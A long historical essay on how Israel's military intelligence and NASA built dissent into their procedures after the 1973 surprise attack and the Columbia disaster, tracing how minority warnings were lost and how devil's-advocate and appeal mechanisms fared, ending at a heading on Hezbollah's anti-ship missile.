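# Institutionalized dissent after warning failures: Israel's devil's-advocate unit, NASA's technical authority, and what AI incident review could take from them

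## How minority warnings were lost in October 1973 and January 2003

Institutionalized dissent is disagreement built into an organization's procedures. The organization may assign someone to argue the other side, give someone the power to withhold approval, or let anyone take an objection over a superior's head. Organizations tend to adopt it after a disaster that someone inside had foreseen. Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, known by its Hebrew acronym AMAN, created an office to contradict its own analysts after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973. NASA set up an engineering authority independent of its programs, and a formal process for raising disagreements, after it lost the space shuttle Columbia on 1 February 2003.

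Each disaster had a minority warning, which is a warning from a few people inside an organization that officially judges the danger to be absent or small. Responding to a danger takes four stages: someone notices a sign, someone reports it, the organization interprets it, and someone with authority decides what to do. The Israeli and American warnings failed at different stages. This matters when designing a remedy, because fixing blocked reporting does little if everyone has already received the warning but nobody believes it.

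### The surprise attack of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked together on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israel had the upper hand after nineteen days of fighting, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died. Its whole defense plan depended on mobilizing the reserves in time to meet an attack, which it had not done. The Israeli defense columnist Amir Oren explains in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (2022) that the country was too poor to afford a large standing army, so in the early 1950s it had settled for conscripts, a small professional cadre, and reservists to be called up in an emergency. The economy could not have borne frequent false alarms, but failing to warn of a real attack could mean losing the border.

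The government relied almost entirely on AMAN for warning of war. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, ran agents, and the Foreign Ministry had diplomats, but neither had a substantial research staff. Ministers therefore heard only one national estimate, from AMAN's director, Major General Eli Zeira.

His estimate rested on two propositions that Israelis later called "the conception". The first was that Egypt would not start a war until it had obtained advanced strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles from the Soviet bloc, because without them it could neither offset the Israeli Air Force nor hit targets deep inside Israel. The second was that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. He therefore considered the probability of war low as long as the aircraft and missiles had not arrived.

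This was no lazy guess. It drew on excellent sources, and for several years events seemed to bear it out, which made its holders surer of it each time. But it described an Egyptian plan for a grand campaign to retake large parts of the Sinai peninsula, and during 1972 President Anwar Sadat dropped that plan. He chose a limited attack under the cover of improved air defenses, aiming to take a little ground and so force a negotiation over the rest. The missing aircraft no longer mattered, and AMAN went on counting them. (Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad, later claimed that he had passed on word of the new strategy. Zeira denied it.)

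By the first days of October there was a lot of evidence against the theory. The Egyptian and Syrian armies were in emergency deployment along the borders, and Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast. On the night of 4 October, AMAN's intercepts showed that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. AMAN collected all this and reported it to ministers, but it interpreted the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. Zeira later testified that the evacuation troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. He kept the theory anyway, and AMAN's leadership still held to it a few hours before the attack.

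Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov disagreed. He was a junior intelligence analyst at Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the Egyptian front. On 1 October he gave his superiors a paper arguing that the Egyptian deployment could be preparation for war and that the exercise might be camouflage. He repeated the argument in a second paper on 3 October. The command's intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, did not send the papers on, and the command's report left out Siman-Tov's view. Zeira learned of the papers only months later, during the work of the Agranat Commission, the state inquiry that the government appointed after the war.

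The evidence doesn't show that Siman-Tov's warning would have changed the outcome. AMAN's headquarters already had stronger indications than his and had explained them away, so senior officers would probably have dismissed his papers under the same theory had they received them. His case does show that a warning can be lost early, without anyone having to argue against it.

AMAN's share of the blame is still disputed. The Agranat Commission blamed mainly the army and its intelligence officers, several of whom lost their posts, and proposed reforms to break AMAN's hold on intelligence assessment. Oren argues that the commission was protecting Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defense Minister Moshe Dayan. Yigael Yadin, a commission member and former chief of staff, had proposed much the same reforms in 1963, and Oren suggests that he diagnosed the 1973 failure to fit them. Oren also notes that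 King Hussein of Jordan warned Meir in person on 25 September that Syrian forces had moved into position to attack. Meir told the commission about the warning, but the Israeli public did not learn of it until fifteen years later. Oren thinks that Meir and Dayan, three weeks from an election and confident that the army could throw back any invasion, judged it worse to act on the signs than to wait.

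The weakest part of Oren's argument is his claim that Yadin was motivated by hope of a seat in Meir's cabinet, for which he offers no document. The Hussein meeting is stronger evidence. Meir heard the warning from the king himself, so she did not depend on AMAN for everything she knew. But in the last hours before the attack, after the Mossad's best Egyptian source had given his own warning, political and military leaders began to act as though war was coming, while AMAN's chiefs still doubted it. The leaders' estimate of the odds therefore did affect what they did. It seems fair to conclude that AMAN's error was real and that it suited leaders who had their own reasons to wait. Oren himself acknowledges that giving leaders three or four assessments instead of one does not guarantee that they will choose the right one.

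### Columbia's foam and the requests for pictures

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam broke away from the shuttle's external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and opened a breach in the leading edge of the left wing, which was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant material. On the way home sixteen days later, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure from within. The orbiter broke up sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven astronauts died. The board (CAIB) had thirteen members, was led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, and published its findings on 26 August 2003, according to the NASA historian Jennifer Troxell's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Synopsis*, which also lists the board's members and early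 recommendations.

Foam had been hitting shuttles from the beginning. The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the vehicle, yet after Columbia's first flight in 1981 technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had pictures, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 small craters in their tiles. The largest pieces came from the left "bipod ramp", a hand-sculpted wedge of foam where the tank joins the orbiter. When that ramp first shed a large chunk, in 1983, NASA classed the event as an anomaly that it had to resolve before the next flight. It treated repairing the tiles as the resolution, and none of the review papers mentioned correcting the cause.

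Engineers had first regarded a strike as a serious threat. Over two decades it became "in-family", NASA's term for a problem that it had met before, analyzed and understood, and then a "turnaround" issue, which meant repair work between flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance, the process by which people come to accept repeated departures from expected performance. She drew the idea from the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, where hot gas had damaged the booster rockets' rubber seals on several flights before one seal failed. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she also wrote most of CAIB's eighth chapter, which compares the two accidents.

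The concept differs from ordinary rule-breaking. Nobody hid the foam strikes or knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Managers took each safe landing as evidence that foam was harmless, but it told them only about the pieces that had come off so far and the places they had hit.

On the shuttle flight of October 2002, STS-112, a chunk of the same ramp hit a ring on one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing it as an anomaly. The program's managers declined, the first time they had done so for a known loss from that ramp. They gave the tank's engineers a deadline for finding the cause, which was eventually postponed until after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing its mission, reread the argument for continuing to fly after STS-112 and told her boss that it "was lousy then and still is". CAIB read her concern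 as already being about whether the next launch would be delayed.

*Decision-making during the flight*, a section in chapter six of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, gives the hour-by-hour record. Photo analysts spotted the strike the day after launch. They had no clear view of the impact and had never seen such a large piece of debris hit so late in the ascent, so they sent the film clip to hundreds of people and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. That afternoon, before any analysis had started, program managers indicated that they saw no safety issue and no need to work through the holiday weekend.

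A Debris Assessment Team of engineers from NASA and its contractors analyzed the foam strike. Their main tool was Crater, a program for predicting how deep debris would cut into a tile. Its test data came from pieces of about three cubic inches, and the foam was some 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile, but the team discounted the result because the program had overstated damage in tests with small pieces. For the wing's edge they used a similar formula based on ice, which predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario the foam struck there at 21 degrees, but they judged that it would not get through because foam is less dense than ice. Some of them were uneasy about that judgment. They agreed that only pictures could show where the foam had hit.

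Three requests went up, by three routes:

- Bob Page, head of the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, on the second day of the flight.
- Bob White, a contractor manager whose staff were on the debris team, asked Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration, on the sixth day.
- Rodney Rocha, the debris team's NASA co-chair, e-mailed his own engineering manager, Paul Shack, the same day, asking whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

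On the seventh day, Hale and Austin's inquiries set the military planning in motion. When Ham heard of it, she tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. She asked several managers, who all said they had none, but she did not ask the debris team. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes that CAIB obtained, she reasoned that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed something. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures might be.

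The team then heard that managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When investigators from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) later asked what that phrase meant, most of the engineers shrugged. They needed pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but to get the pictures they had to show that the damage was bad. A spaceflight program ordinarily has to prove that a vehicle is safe, but CAIB wrote that the engineers found themselves "having to prove that the situation was unsafe". The board recalls that the Challenger inquiry had found NASA demanding the same backward proof from the company that made the boosters on the night before Challenger's launch.

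Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators that he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day a mission operations representative offered to try to get the pictures through her own channels. He declined because he thought program managers would have to agree and would not.

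On 24 January the team presented its findings to a room so full that people stood in the hallway outside. The team found no safety-of-flight issue but stressed how uncertain that finding was. An hour later a manager summarized the briefing aloud for Ham's team, without the charts, and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked whether the damage was only a turnaround issue. He said it was, and nobody asked a technical question. The meeting's official minutes do not mention the foam.

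The popular version of the story leaves out that Rocha himself reviewed the last piece of analysis on 26 January and reported no safety-of-flight issue. The next day a manager asked a group of engineers directly, and they all agreed, though they still wanted the pictures. Their warning was that they could not tell whether the shuttle was safe but could find out. A confident manager could much more easily hear that as reassurance than a warning that the shuttle would burn up.

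### Where each warning stopped

Siman-Tov's report went no further than the headquarters where he worked, so nobody above it could interpret his papers or act on them. The Columbia engineers' warning got much further. Managers knew of the strike within a day, and some of them discussed in e-mails how foam could destroy an orbiter. But they had settled what the strike meant before the analysis began, so further evidence seemed unnecessary to them, and they cancelled the request for it almost as a matter of course.

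NASA had safety staff whose job was to catch overlooked warnings. They attended the meetings, but the agency's highest-ranking safety official deferred to the shuttle managers when told of a possible request for pictures of Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced this partly to programs paying the safety offices that were supposed to check them. The board also found that dissenting opinions had trouble rising through the hierarchy, even though NASA had an anonymous reporting system.

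### Three remedies and five tests

Reformers have answered such failures in three ways, and people often run them together under the heading of "speaking up".

The first remedy is to assign a devil's advocate to write the case against the official estimate, whether or not he believes it. The role is meant to correct how evidence is interpreted. AMAN's headquarters had plenty of evidence against the conception in October 1973, and an officer ordered to assemble it into a rival account could have done so without seeing Siman-Tov's papers. But a devil's advocate can only argue, and a minister who prefers to wait may still do so after reading his case.

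An engineer who owns a technical requirement, and does not answer for cost or schedule, can block a decision by refusing to waive that requirement. The Navy's submarine safety program, which CAIB cited as a model, similarly bars program managers from adjusting a safety requirement on their own approval. This power helps only when someone proposes an action that can be blocked. It could have stopped a launch after the October 2002 foam loss, but once Columbia was in orbit there was no launch left to stop. In Israel the danger lay in doing nothing, which a veto cannot prevent.

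A route of appeal lets anyone take a disagreement past his own superiors, and it is meant to improve reporting. It would have suited Siman-Tov well. Rocha's case is less encouraging, because he had a second route available and did not use it. Members of his team told the investigators that they feared ridicule from colleagues and managers if they raised contrary views, and people with that fear will not use a channel when it is most needed.

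Judging whether any of these arrangements works is easier with a standard that does not depend on how events turned out. Siman-Tov and the debris team are famous because events proved them right, but every large organization also receives warnings that come to nothing. A warning counts here as *kept alive* if it passes five tests, even if decision-makers reject it.

| Test | Siman-Tov, 1973 | Columbia engineers, 2003 |
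|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote it down | Yes, twice | Yes, though the minutes of the key meeting omit the strike |
| It reached the person who decides | No | In part: Ham knew of a request but never asked the team about it |
| It got a reasoned answer | No | No: the team heard of a refusal and had to guess at the reasons |
| It could change an action | No: mobilization was possible, but nobody able to order it saw the papers | No: managers assumed, without study, that nothing could be done |
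| Someone reopened it when new evidence came | No: the second paper went the way of the first | No: a late military offer of pictures got low priority, and nobody took any |

The fourth test needs the most care. CAIB worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home, so the managers' assumption that nothing could be done was open to challenge, but nobody challenged it during the flight. Decision-makers who believe they have no options rarely see the point of a warning, so the test covers whether they looked for options as well as whether they had any.

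## Israel creates a devil's-advocate unit and US intelligence does not, 1973 to 1983

American intelligence misread the autumn of 1973 much as AMAN did. On 4 October the United States Intelligence Board, made up of the heads of the American intelligence agencies, still called a major Arab-Israeli war unlikely. The CIA's daily bulletin for 6 October, the day of the attack, reported that neither side seemed bent on starting one. Officials in both countries then proposed a permanent devil's advocate inside intelligence. AMAN set one up. The Americans studied the proposal for more than a year before dropping it, and its opponents put their reasons in writing.

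### What the Agranat Commission asked for

Popular accounts credit the Israeli unit to the Agranat Commission. The cabinet set the commission's brief on 18 November 1973. According to the interim report of the Agranat Commission (1974), the commission was to examine the information available in the days before the war, how military and civilian bodies had assessed it, and how the army had deployed and fought until it contained the attack. The first of the commission's three published reports, dated 1 April 1974, contained its recommendations for institutions, including the intelligence community, according to *The "Agranat Commission" Report*, a summary by the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive.

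The commission's recommendations included an intelligence adviser for the prime minister and research bodies outside AMAN that could produce rival estimates.

Israel did create rivals to AMAN after the war. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) notes that the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the internal security service, the Shin Bet, acquired analysis departments, and that the army told its regional commands to produce analyses that would compete with AMAN's. Yosef Kuperwasser, who is not a neutral witness because he ran AMAN's research division for five years until June 2006, maintains that only AMAN can put the whole picture together. If he is right, the rivals can dispute parts of an estimate, but a prime minister who wants a complete one can still get it only from AMAN.

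The plan for an adviser to the prime minister fared worse. Kuperwasser writes that the adviser was to oversee and coordinate the three services and give the prime minister a unified opinion, but several attempts to create the post were short-lived. The services made it known they would isolate any such adviser, and successive prime ministers did not want a go-between disturbing their relations with the services. The prime ministers' reluctance also kept the National Security Council, founded in March 1999, from taking over the job. The State Comptroller of Israel (1999) still listed the adviser among the questions that successive committees had taken up since 1963. Israel thus produced more rival estimates without giving the prime minister somebody to weigh them, which made the estimates less useful.

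Eyal Pascovich, in a 2018 article in *Intelligence and National Security*, presents the devil's advocate as a change that AMAN made to itself. Kuperwasser's account is consistent with this, since he attributes the adviser to the commission but describes the devil's advocate as one of AMAN's own tools. The State Comptroller's list of questions offers a little more support. It covers responsibility for warning, the flow of information, advice to the prime minister and the standing of the research bodies. It doesn't mention an internal critic, although a short list could easily leave out a very small office.

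The best evidence for the popular version comes from a book published by the Israeli army's own press, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza's *פרקליט השטן* ("Devil's Advocate", 2023). (David Siman-Tov, the co-author, is not the lieutenant of 1973.) They had access to internal AMAN documents, some still classified, according to Michael's Hebrew review, *קשה דרכה של הבקרה המודיעינית ופתלתלה, אך אין בלתה* (2023). Their introduction attributes the unit, the dissenting memo open to analysts and the competition between agencies together to the scar of the war and the commission's conclusions. But this is a loose remark, made within a question about whether these tools have stood the test of time, and the introduction cites no passage of the commission's report to support it.

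Pascovich's version is therefore more likely, though a passage in the commission's reports recommending such an office would disprove it. If AMAN did set up the unit by its own decision, it can also reshape or neglect it. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza ask whether Israel should move the unit to the national level and establish it in law, which implies that it has neither protection now.

### The Revision Department

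The unit received its charter in 1975 and had a staff of two officers. Its formal name translates as Revision or Control Department, but Israelis know it better as *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from Talmudic debate that means roughly "the contrary is probable". (The "tenth man" rule, by which one adviser in ten must dispute whatever the other nine agree on, comes from a zombie film and not from AMAN.)

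In 1983 the unit began to report directly to AMAN's director. Until then its criticism had to pass through other officers, so the unit depended on their goodwill, as Lieutenant Siman-Tov had.

Amos Gilboa, a retired brigadier general who once headed AMAN's research, lists the rights that let the unit do more than offer suggestions. It chooses its own subjects and sees nearly raw material. Nobody else may edit its papers, which go to national leaders as well as to AMAN's chiefs.

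Each of these addresses something that went wrong in October 1973. A unit that waits for assignments will rarely be asked to challenge the estimate its superiors are most sure of. Access to near-raw material matters because a critic who read only AMAN's finished reports on the Egyptian build-up would have started from the conclusion he was supposed to test. The ban on editing keeps a superior from leaving out a dissent, as Siman-Tov's superior did. Circulation to national leaders lets ministers hear opinions other than the director's.

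None of the four rights obliges anyone to reply. The design meets two of the five tests for keeping a warning alive, because it ensures that someone writes the warning down and that it reaches the decision-makers. They still choose whether to give it a reasoned answer, act on it or come back to it later.

Kuperwasser describes the officers as highly experienced, known for unconventional thinking and respected by the analysts whose work they criticize. He says they write papers arguing against the research division's current assessments and examine sudden changes for the worse that nobody in the defense establishment expects.

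Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza explain that every contrary paper has to open with a concise statement of the official view. This is difficult because the official view is often too vague to state. If analysts write that the likelihood of war has risen because one side might miscalculate, they have not said whether it is now high or low, so they can claim to have been right whether or not war comes. The officer writing the contrary paper may find a clear sentence in a written plan or estimate, or in a leader's question. Otherwise, he reconstructs the view from briefings and summaries of discussions, or borrows a claim from the press, academics or foreign diplomats that matches the mood inside the organization. Stating the official view is also useful in itself because it shows the analysts how little they may have committed themselves to.

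The officer then decides how his argument will relate to the official view. A 2017 article by two members of the department described four options, and Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza build on it. In the classic approach, he argues the opposite of the official estimate. If the research division judges that the Palestinian organization Hamas does not intend to start a round of fighting this summer, he asserts that it does, then gathers every fact and argument in favor and ignores the rest. He doesn't have to believe the conclusion, because he is working like a lawyer for a client and leaves the verdict to the reader. This is *assigned dissent*, a contrary case that someone argues because it is his job.

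The unit also writes papers using what the book calls the "shadow" approach, in which its officers study the same intelligence as the analysts and report their own conclusions. A leader can be more confident in a conclusion that both groups reach, and can focus discussion on the points where they differ. A shadow paper that disagrees with the analysts is *sincere dissent*, because its writers believe what they wrote. A third kind of paper raises questions that the analysts have not asked. A fourth resembles academic peer review and sets out where an argument is strong, weak or unclear, without claiming that its conclusion is wrong.

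The department has used all four over the years, so readers need to know which kind each paper is. A lawyer's brief omits contrary evidence on purpose, so a minister who takes it for the unit's considered opinion will trust it too much. The opposite mistake is probably worse. After reading a dozen exercises in contradiction, he may mistake a real warning for another exercise.

The last decision is how the unit should deliver its criticism. An officer can gather tips informally, rely on outside experts and publish without notice, hoping that the shock will make people think. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza see the appeal, but they point out that a small office learns most of what it knows from the people it criticizes. If those people exclude it from their discussions, its papers arrive late and miss facts. The officers can instead work with the analysts and show them drafts, which makes criticism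 easier to accept. But this also exposes a couple of officers to the influence of a much larger division and to the awkwardness of telling colleagues they are wrong. The three writers recommend a middle course, which is sensible but hard to specify.

### A memo open to every analyst

AMAN also allows any of its ordinary analysts to write a "different opinion" memo criticizing the conclusions of his or her own department. Unlike a devil's advocate, the analyst argues a view he or she actually holds. The system costs nothing to maintain and draws on the people who know a subject best, whereas the Revision Department cannot be expert in everything.

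Kuperwasser says that senior officers do not criticize analysts who write such memos, but he adds in a footnote that analysts do not write them regularly. He suggests this may be because drafters already include various opinions in an official assessment, so an analyst may find his view there and not need to write separately.

That explanation could be true, but it is also the one you would expect from the man who ran the research division. Analysts would be just as silent if they doubted that their careers would survive a dissent, so a count of memos cannot show whether they are content or cautious. Comparing the memos with what analysts say in private might show this, but Kuperwasser reports no such comparison.

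He also does not say who receives the memos, although he does say who receives the devil's advocate's papers. If a junior officer's superior has no interest in passing his view on, the memo's usefulness depends on who receives it.

### The American proposal

William Colby had been director of central intelligence for only a month when the war began. In that post he ran the CIA and oversaw the other American intelligence agencies. On 27 October 1973 he sent a critique of the agencies' performance to Henry Kissinger, secretary of state and President Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger had already remarked that the agencies had failed less at finding facts than at interpreting them, and Colby agreed. He wanted to build into the process "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus".

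His staff recommended a "challenge mechanism" outside the intelligence community to deal with self-reinforcing consensus and with analysts dulled by long exposure to tension. According to the covering memo, "Everyone wants a challenge mechanism," but people would disagree about the details.

The mechanism would join a system in which the CIA had recently abolished its Office of National Estimates. That office's senior board had questioned every major estimate before it went out, with one or more members in effect playing devil's advocate. Its replacements, the national intelligence officers, were each responsible for estimates on a region or subject. They had no drafting staff and relied on analysts who mainly reported the day's events and so had less time and detachment for second thoughts.

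General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the intelligence community, began experimenting with devil's advocacy at once. In January 1974 he had one of his staff act as devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts from across the agencies. Graham then asked how the role could become permanent, especially for estimates that had passed unanimously year after year. He proposed attaching a clearly labelled "artificial" dissent to these. By November his staff had tried a devil's advocate three times, once on a paper about Soviet détente policy.

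The study was due in June 1974 and appeared in November. The Product Review Division, a small evaluation office on Colby's staff, based it mainly on interviews with national intelligence officers and with current and former managers of the offices that produced intelligence. The division reasoned that these people would determine whether any scheme succeeded. The interviews were a fair way to learn whether managers would tolerate a challenger, but managers were poor judges of whether they needed one, because the challenger would be questioning their own papers.

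Opinion was heavily against a permanent institution, but the division still set out options ranging from a single challenger appointed for one occasion, to a panel of three or four eminent outsiders, to a new office as large as the whole structure of national intelligence officers. It also observed that managers of intelligence production generally found the options least likely to have any real effect the most acceptable.

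In February 1975, General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise that did not include a standing office. The national intelligence officer in charge of an estimate would ensure that it adequately represented minority views. He would also report to Colby or the Intelligence Board on the main disputes and how far he and his committee had considered contrary opinions. Some estimates would also have a devil's advocate, a senior officer who would develop the opposing case throughout the work and seek out other dissenters. An estimate would qualify if it was unusually important, if its judgments were plainly controversial, or if being wrong would seriously harm American policy.

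| | Revision Department after 1983 | Wilson's compromise of February 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Who dissents | A permanent office | One senior officer, appointed for one estimate |
| Who chooses the subject | The office itself | The deputy in charge of the national intelligence officers |
| Who receives the dissent | AMAN's director and national leaders | Colby or the Intelligence Board, in writing, when an error could do very serious damage |
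| Who must show that they considered it | Nobody, among the rights that Gilboa lists | The officer in charge of the estimate |

Wilson's version was much weaker on independence. George Carver, the deputy who would decide when to appoint a devil's advocate, had just written the sharpest attack on the idea. But Wilson's version required an officer to report how thoroughly he had weighed the contrary view, which Gilboa's list does not. An officer who has to do that is at least part of the way to giving the contrary view a reasoned answer.

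No known record shows that Colby responded to the compromise in any way, and the Intelligence Board does not seem to have formally discussed it. The proposal had failed at the third of the five tests.

### The objections and the replies

One complaint was that a devil's advocate is artificial. People interviewed by the Product Review Division expected him to drift toward extreme positions, partly because everyone, including him, would know he was playing a part. Graham's labelled annex would have kept readers from mistaking the devil's advocate's arguments for real disagreement, but it would not have made anyone take those arguments seriously.

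Richard Shryock, who headed the division and had led its inquiry into the October failure, had a better answer. He thought the challenger's main audience should be the analysts, whose occupational hazards were preconceptions, self-reinforcing consensus, and absorption in daily reporting. They needed someone to remind them that they might have overlooked or unconsciously suppressed something important. That person would not have to know as much as they did or believe an opposing theory, as long as he looked at the problem from a different perspective. This argument supports a challenger who asks questions more than one who must deliver a finished counter-estimate.

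Managers also worried about the effect on policymakers. One national intelligence officer asked whether, after the devil's advocate had put forward another position, he was simply to leave policymakers to worry about it with no reason to think it correct. Carver thought this would confuse them. Yet Kissinger, the most important of those policymakers, had told Colby in June 1973 that he wanted alternative interpretations rather than consensus language. (He had been less receptive in 1970, when he received a new kind of CIA paper on Soviet strategic weapons, intended for the president, and never passed it on.) Several managers conceded that a worst-case paper made sense where an unlikely outcome would do grave harm. That reasoning applies to a surprise attack, and it answers most of Carver's objection, since a leader can take precautions against something he still considers improbable.

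In his memo, which he titled "Devilish Advocacy", Carver also argued that majorities were sometimes wrong, but that it was rash to assume they were "invariably wrong", and that doing so showed little confidence in the analysts' knowledge and objectivity. The argument is flawed, because someone can check a calculation without assuming that it contains an error. But it was a shrewd forecast of how analysts would feel, and Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza support it when they warn that people who receive too much criticism on one subject stop believing that the critic is objective. Carver also conceded that papers on vital interests, and papers on which almost everybody agreed, needed particular care.

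The managers gave most weight to the objection that challenge belongs in everyday work. They argued that analysts, branch chiefs and colleagues in other agencies should question a judgment at each step, and that by the time a separate office sees the draft, it is too late to change much. Even one supporter of a devil's advocate told the division that the institution mattered less than the philosophy behind the work.

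Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza argue the reverse, that a culture of criticism will not develop without an institution. They say that people protect their egos and that researchers especially define themselves by their intellect, so it is unrealistic to expect them to find their own blind spots unprompted. They compare the unit to a car's side mirror. Their book is not a disinterested source, since AMAN's director supported its publication and members of the unit helped prepare it. They also admit that many people, including heads of research bodies, doubt that the unit works. On this point, though, the events of October 1973 support them. AMAN's analysts had every opportunity to question one another, yet they settled on the same explanation, as did the Americans. Routine discussion brings out differences that already exist, so when everyone agrees, somebody has to supply a different view.

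In 1978 the political scientist Richard Betts argued, in a *World Politics* article on why intelligence failures are inevitable, that standing devil's advocacy becomes a ritual. Colleagues who know that the advocate objects because it is his job can hear him out politely and carry on as before. The organization may even be worse off than it was without him, because it can now cite the hearing as proof that it considered the alternatives.

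Israel's unit tries to avoid this problem by choosing its subjects selectively and varying its methods. The book's advice to the unit's officers is close to Betts's argument. It says that writing on too many subjects weakens the unit's criticism, while writing too seldom lets people forget that the unit exists. Writing selectively delays the point at which readers treat the criticism as a ritual, but it doesn't remove the cause, because readers still know that the unit's job is to disagree. Shadow papers are a stronger defense if readers can tell that the officers believe what they write.

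Wilson's occasional devil's advocate would have avoided the ritual, since appointing one would have signalled that something about this estimate was worrying. But someone has to be worried before making the appointment, and before the 1973 war the people who would have made it had no doubts about the estimate. A permanent office may be ignored, but it still seems the better choice for surprise attack, because an occasional one is most likely to be missing when the consensus is most mistaken. Psychologists later studied part of Betts's problem in the laboratory by testing whether an objection loses its force when listeners know that someone was told to make it.

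### Later American attempts

American intelligence kept returning to the idea, though its best-known attempt had a separate origin. In 1976, at the urging of the president's outside advisory board on intelligence, the CIA let teams of outsiders, each known as a Team B, compete with its own analysts on three questions about Soviet strategic forces. The teams on air defenses and missile accuracy worked quietly and constructively. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives in general and produced a long polemic against the analysts, which promptly leaked. Its members believed what they wrote, so nobody could have dismissed them as merely playing devil's advocate. The problem was that the exercise gave a platform to outsiders hostile to détente who had pressed for a harder line.

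A Senior Review Panel, which originally had three members, all experts, began vetting major CIA papers in 1977. Its duties included playing devil's advocate. Five years later the panel judged that the technique had a mixed record but could be valuable, and recommended trying it on one or two subjects. In 1985 the CIA's in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, reprinted an Israeli officer's account of how AMAN's unit worked.

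US intelligence got a lasting unit only after another surprise, the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days later George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, ordered the creation of a "red cell" to think unconventionally about any analytic question that mattered. The CIA had it running within days. The Red Cell was small and stood outside the main analytic offices, and its papers were meant to provoke thought without claiming authority. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own service, also created a devil's advocate post. After the agencies wrongly reported weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which made the new director of national intelligence responsible for "red team" analysis of the agencies' conclusions. The analytic standards of 2007 called for alternative analysis "where appropriate",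 which left the people writing an estimate to judge whether it needed a challenge.

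## The Israeli unit's record of right and wrong dissents, 1983 to 2011

AMAN's Revision Department contradicted the analysts for decades, and enough is now public about a few of its dissents to compare them with what happened. Nearly everything known about them comes from one chapter of the 2023 history by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza. In it, three retired officers of the unit, Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel, describe cases they worked on. The chapter includes a warning that each account is one side's testimony.

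### Withdrawal from Lebanon, 1998 to 2000

In the late 1990s the Israeli army held a strip of southern Lebanon against Hezbollah, the Shiite militia backed by Iran and Syria. In 1997, a helicopter disaster killed 73 soldiers on their way there, and an ambush killed 12 men from a naval commando force. AMAN still advised against leaving without Syria's agreement. It expected Hezbollah to follow the army to the border and attack northern Israel, causing more Israeli casualties than staying would.

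On 27 March 1998 the unit issued a formal contrary paper by Even, who forecast that a one-sided withdrawal would significantly reduce attacks on Israel, at least for the next few years. He argued that Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had long wanted the Israelis out and would not risk bringing them back by raiding across the border. Hezbollah's supporters in the south wanted to rebuild, and Syria wanted Washington to stop regarding it as a sponsor of terrorism. Even had no new intelligence and was reasoning from each side's interests. He also believed what he wrote, so his dissent was sincere even though it took the form of an assigned one. In a second paper, on 13 May 1999, the unit went further, saying Hezbollah would not act against the northern border after a withdrawal.

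AMAN's leaders discussed the papers at a series of meetings and rejected them. They thought a withdrawal would be Hezbollah's greatest achievement and would tempt the Palestinians and the Arab states to imitate it. Kashi took over the unit in November 1999 and repeated the dissent four times before the army left. In early 2000 the head of the research division's northern branch had a captain write an internal paper challenging the division's estimate, and she too concluded that Hezbollah would refrain from terrorism after a withdrawal. The division's leaders considered her argument seriously but kept their estimate.

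Ehud Barak, who became prime minister in the summer of 1999, was more receptive. His military secretary and his intelligence aide said that the unit's papers helped him in his discussions. But he had told the army's chief of staff that he would leave Lebanon by July 2000, with or without a Syrian agreement, so the unit was giving him arguments for a decision he had already made.

The army left in late May 2000. Attacks along the border fell, and until 2006 Hezbollah aimed most of the remaining ones at one disputed sector. Yossi Baidatz, a former head of AMAN's research division, considered this the unit's greatest success, but the credit belongs to the 1998 paper. The unqualified forecast of 1999 failed within five months of the withdrawal, when Hezbollah carried out an abduction at Har Dov on the border. Another abduction set off the war of July 2006. AMAN's fear of imitation is also hard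 to dismiss. The second Palestinian uprising began four months after the withdrawal, though the withdrawal may not have encouraged it.

The unit's explanations also conflicted. Even had assumed Hezbollah wanted Israel out. Kashi thought Hezbollah needed the Israelis to stay, because without them it would lose its claim to be Lebanon's defender. He read its attacks in May 2000 as an attempt to delay the withdrawal. Both theories predicted a quieter border, so the quiet can't show which was right.

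### Hezbollah's anti-ship missile, 2003 to 2006

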